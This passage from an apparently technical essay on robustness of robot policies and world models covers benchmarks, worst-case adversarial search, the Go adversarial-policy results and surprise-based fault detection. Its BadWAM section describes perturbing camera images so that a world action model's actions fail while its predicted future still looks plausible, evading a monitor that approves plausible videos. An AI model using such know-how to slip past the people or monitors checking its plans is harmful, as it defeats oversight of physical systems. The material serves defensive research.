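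The main robustness benchmarks provide little evidence about any of this. None of LIBERO-Plus's seven factors changes mass or friction. Colosseum V2 tests 19 kinds of change, but size is the only physical property of the objects that it alters. Morgan and colleagues found that changing the size of the object the robot handles made no difference or even helped, since a bigger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. With two arms, π0.5 lost an average of only 4.1% of its success rate across two size changes and randomised starting positions, although the randomised positions alone caused a 51.4% loss. If the three changes count equally, the size changes must have raised success by about a fifth on average, which is only two or three percentage points because π0.5 started from 12.6%. The simulator also doesn't fully model friction, so its results are weak evidence about changed dynamics.

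### Objects that move on their own

When an object moves unexpectedly, the robot's reaction time matters as much as its knowledge of physics. In the earlier example of an 8 cm gripper and a 5 cm cube, the cube could be up to 1.5 cm out of place and still fit in the gripper. A cube on a conveyor belt moving at 20 cm per second travels that distance in 75 milliseconds.

π0.5 needs about 63 milliseconds just to compute a chunk of actions, and then more time to carry it out. DreamZero's chunks last 1.6 seconds, during which the cube moves 32 cm. In the five seconds that LingBot-VA needed to compute a chunk, the cube would travel a metre. A policy can compensate by executing only the first few actions of each chunk, but it then has to compute chunks more often, which the slowest WAMs can't do.

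If the cube is at position x and moves at velocity u, the robot can predict that the cube will be near x + uΔ after a delay Δ and aim there. Estimating u requires at least two images or some other record of the past, because a single image doesn't show which way the cube is moving. Wu and colleagues found that past frames slightly reduced a VLA's success on LIBERO, but LIBERO's objects mostly stay still until the robot touches them, so there was little motion to infer.

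A world model can anticipate steady motion, but not a person who reaches in and takes the object. In that case, a fast policy that reacts to each new image may do better than a slow planner with accurate physics. LIBERO-Plus and Colosseum V2 don't test this, because they change where objects start but don't move them during an attempt.

### The worst case instead of the average

An ordinary benchmark estimates a policy's average failure rate over many conditions, while an adversary looks for the condition under which it is most likely to fail. A policy that always fails in 2% of conditions and never in the rest has an average success rate of 98%, but its success rate is zero against an adversary who always chooses one of those conditions. If the policy instead fails in only 0.1% of conditions, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of finding no failures (0.999^1000).

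Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, measured this difference for four VLAs on ordinary LIBERO tasks. They rotated important objects, moved a light and changed its strength and spread, or placed ordinary pictures such as barcodes on the table. They tried random settings first and then used an automated search for the settings that caused the most failures. These are average failure rates, with the random result before the worst one found:

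| Model | Unaltered scenes | Rotated objects | Lighting | Picture on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% / 83% | 38% / 63% | 33% / 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% / 68% | 26% / 48% | 21% / 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% / 86% | 5% / 12% | 12% / 46% |

π0.5 again handled light well. Even a search for the worst lighting raised its failure rate by only eight points, although the researchers excluded lights that would leave the image completely dark or overexposed. Rotation was far more damaging. Some of that loss may come from the difficulty of the task, because the search could turn objects to any angle, and no robot can put something into a bowl that is upside down.

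The worst settings were also quite specific. On the Spatial tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time with the worst rotations. When Liu and colleagues widened the range around those rotations tenfold, its failure rate fell to 18%, the same as with random rotations. π0.5 would therefore appear fairly robust on a benchmark that samples orientations at random.

Training π0.5 on the worst cases cut its worst-case failure rate from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotations, from 45.5% to 24.3% for pictures and from 12.3% to 6.3% for lighting. Its failure rate in unaltered scenes rose only from 4% to 5%. On a real robot arm, all three kinds of change also caused failures, often with jerky or oscillating movements.

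### A plausible future and the wrong action

WAMs seem to offer a safety check that most VLAs lack, since a person or a program can inspect the predicted future before the robot acts. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether an attacker could defeat this check. The attacker alters the camera images before they reach the policy, changing each pixel by at most about 8 of the 256 brightness levels per colour. The instruction, the scene and the physics stay the same.

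They tested three related WAMs in simulation: a latent WAM, one that generates the future and the actions together, and one that generates the future first and then works out the actions. In one version of the attack, the attacker only tries to disrupt the actions. In a stealthier version, the attacker also tries to leave the predicted future unchanged. The success rates on LIBERO were:

| WAM | Normal images | Random noise of the same strength | Attack on the actions | Stealthier attack |
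|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 96.5% | not reported | 43.1% | not applicable |
| Future and actions together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Future first, then actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

A misleading predicted future can't explain the largest drop, from 96.5% to 43.1%, because that model doesn't show one. For the other two models, random noise alone caused about three quarters as much loss as the stealthier attack. So these WAMs are sensitive to image noise in general, and the deliberate attack added about eight percentage points to the loss. The losses were smaller on RoboTwin, where the stealthier attack lowered success from 93.3% to 87.0% and from 92.9% to 76.5%.

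The claim that the future still looked right also needs qualification. When Li and colleagues compared the two attacks, the stealthier one changed the predicted future by an average of 13.04, only 7% less than the ordinary attack's 14.01. The change was smaller in 39 of the 40 tasks. Still, the experiment shows that a WAM's actions can go wrong without a much larger change in its predicted future. A monitor that approves any plausible video would miss such a failure. A better monitor would also check whether the proposed actions would produce that video.

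The attack is still hard to use in practice. The attacker needs access to the digital camera feed, and in the prototype the calculation took about 3 to 31 seconds for each decision. Li and colleagues didn't run it on real robots because they couldn't limit the possible damage in advance. But images altered to mislead one of the three WAMs worked almost as well on the others, so an attacker might not need access to the exact model. An attacker can also corrupt the predicted future. *SteerTrace* (2026) cites a study that does this and then detects the corruption with a model trained to remove noise.

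### A Go program with perfect rules

A more accurate dynamics model would not necessarily protect a robot from an opponent. The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo doesn't have to learn what a move does, because it has the exact rules. It searches a tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to select moves worth considering and to estimate how likely each resulting position is to lead to a win.

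Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This opponent made legal moves and won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it lost the ring, often only one move before.

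The search failed because it could not look far enough ahead. Suppose each turn offers ten reasonable moves and KataGo loses the ring ten moves later. There are ten billion sequences of that length, and a search of ten million positions can cover at most a thousandth of them. KataGo relies on the network's estimates for the rest. If the network rates the ring as safe in all those positions, combining its estimates produces another wrong estimate. The search also mostly explores moves the network recommends, which may not include the one that saves the stones. More search helped but did not fix the problem.

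The robot equivalent is a planner with a perfect physics simulator but an unreliable test of success. It could predict exactly where a glass will end up and still wrongly judge that the glass is safe there. If the robot's dynamics model is learned, an opponent can look for errors in that too. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies this idea to models that learned chess from move sequences, using an opponent that picks legal moves likely to make the model reply with an illegal one.

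Wang and colleagues' opponent also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, though it had not trained against either. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the weakness also affects Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

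This weakness has been hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was one KataGo's developers had already adopted, adding ring positions to its training games. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the original type was to blame. The first two worked well against the attacks used in their training, but new attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

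| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The last two rows are for different attackers. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo. The defences did have some value, because finding a successful attack took more computing power than it had against the undefended program, according to *Beyond the Board*.

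Go should be one of the easier settings for robustness, since the rules are fixed and the opponent has a limited number of legal moves. A robot has to deal with every possible arrangement and camera image. The Go results are also a reason for caution about π0.5's improvement after training on Eva-VLA's worst cases. Researchers would have to search for new worst cases against the retrained model to measure how robust it is.

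### When a prediction turns out wrong

The best argument for world models under changed physics is that they can detect the change. A policy that outputs only actions gives no prediction to check against what happens next. If a world model predicts a 13 cm slide and the camera shows 51 cm, the difference can reveal the change.

One measure of this error is Bayesian surprise,

KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

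where p(z | h) is the state the model expects from the history h, and q(z | h, x) is its estimate after it also receives the new observation x. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If both are bell curves with the same spread σ and their centres are Δ apart, it equals Δ²/(2σ²). With a spread of 1 cm, a prediction that is wrong by 1 cm gives a surprise of 0.5, and one that is wrong by 38 cm gives 722. The narrow prediction that made the model confidently wrong about the waxed table therefore makes its mistake easy to detect.

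Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, used surprise to protect agents from faulty sensors. Their main tests used DreamerV3, a world model that also trains a policy, in the driving simulator CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with hazards. They added glare, jitter, noise and other faults without telling the agent. In CARLA, up to five sensors could fail at once, but at least one always worked. The agent used only the combination of sensors that produced the least surprise. During training, the researchers had switched sensors off at random so that the agent could work with any subset.

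This agent was the most robust of those compared in Safety Gymnasium, and in CARLA it kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed. When the CARLA images were noisy, it also roughly matched an agent trained on images with that kind of noise, although it had not trained on such images itself.

An agent with only one sensor can't switch to another, so Zollicoffer and colleagues had it reject an image if the error in reconstructing it was more than five standard deviations above normal. The agent acted on the state its world model predicted until an acceptable image arrived. They applied a similar filter to Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a video-generating world model from NVIDIA, with faults in 75% of the input frames. The filter raised the average quality score of the generated videos from 0.755 to 0.810. The gain was largest for jitter (0.719 to 0.812) and smallest for blocked views (0.787 to 0.810).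 The score measures the quality and consistency of the video, so it doesn't show that a robot would complete more tasks.

These experiments don't test changed physics, where rejecting the image would be harmful. When a camera fails, the agent should trust its prediction over the image. But on a waxed table the image is right and the prediction is wrong, so an agent that rejects the image will keep planning for a block that it believes is 38 cm from its real position. The single-sensor filter wouldn't detect the wax, because it checks only whether an image looks unusual without the history, and a block that has slid too far looks normal.

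A robot therefore has to work out why its prediction failed. If only one camera's readings differ from the prediction, that camera is probably faulty. If the cameras and touch sensors all match one another but not the prediction, the world has probably changed. Timing also helps, because a faulty camera causes prediction errors even when the robot is still, while a slippery table causes them only after a push. LeWorldModel is more sensitive to moved objects than to changed colours, which gives some reason to hope that robots can tell these causes apart.

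Once the robot detects that the physics has changed, one measurement can be enough for it to adapt. Suppose the first push on the waxed table was meant to move the block 10 cm but moved it 40 cm. The robot can estimate k as 40/10 = 4. The block is now 30 cm past its goal, so the robot plans a push back that its old model predicts will move the block 7.5 cm, and the block slides 30 cm to the goal. If the model takes friction as an input, the robot could instead update the friction value and use it for other movements too. Until the estimate is reliable, the robot can push more gently and check the result more often.

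Larger changes may need further training on new attempts, as in Hansen and Wang's experiments. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster option for some visual changes. The method compares a WAM's internal activity on normal and altered inputs to find the direction in which it differs. While the robot runs, it measures how far the activity is from its normal value along that direction and corrects the difference, without retraining. This made Cosmos-Policy more robust to camera changes, image noise and new gripper positions. The researchers predicted that the method would work poorly on LingBot-VA, whose normal and altered activity was hard to separate, and tests confirmed this. The method also needs examples of the change in advance, so it suits a known camera problem better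 than an unexpected coat of wax.

A warning triggered by a failed prediction comes only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable when a block slides too far, but not when a glass slides off the table. Against an opponent, the warning may not come at all. KataGo computed the board position after each move exactly, so there was no prediction error to trigger a warning, and its estimate of who was winning usually changed too late to save the game.
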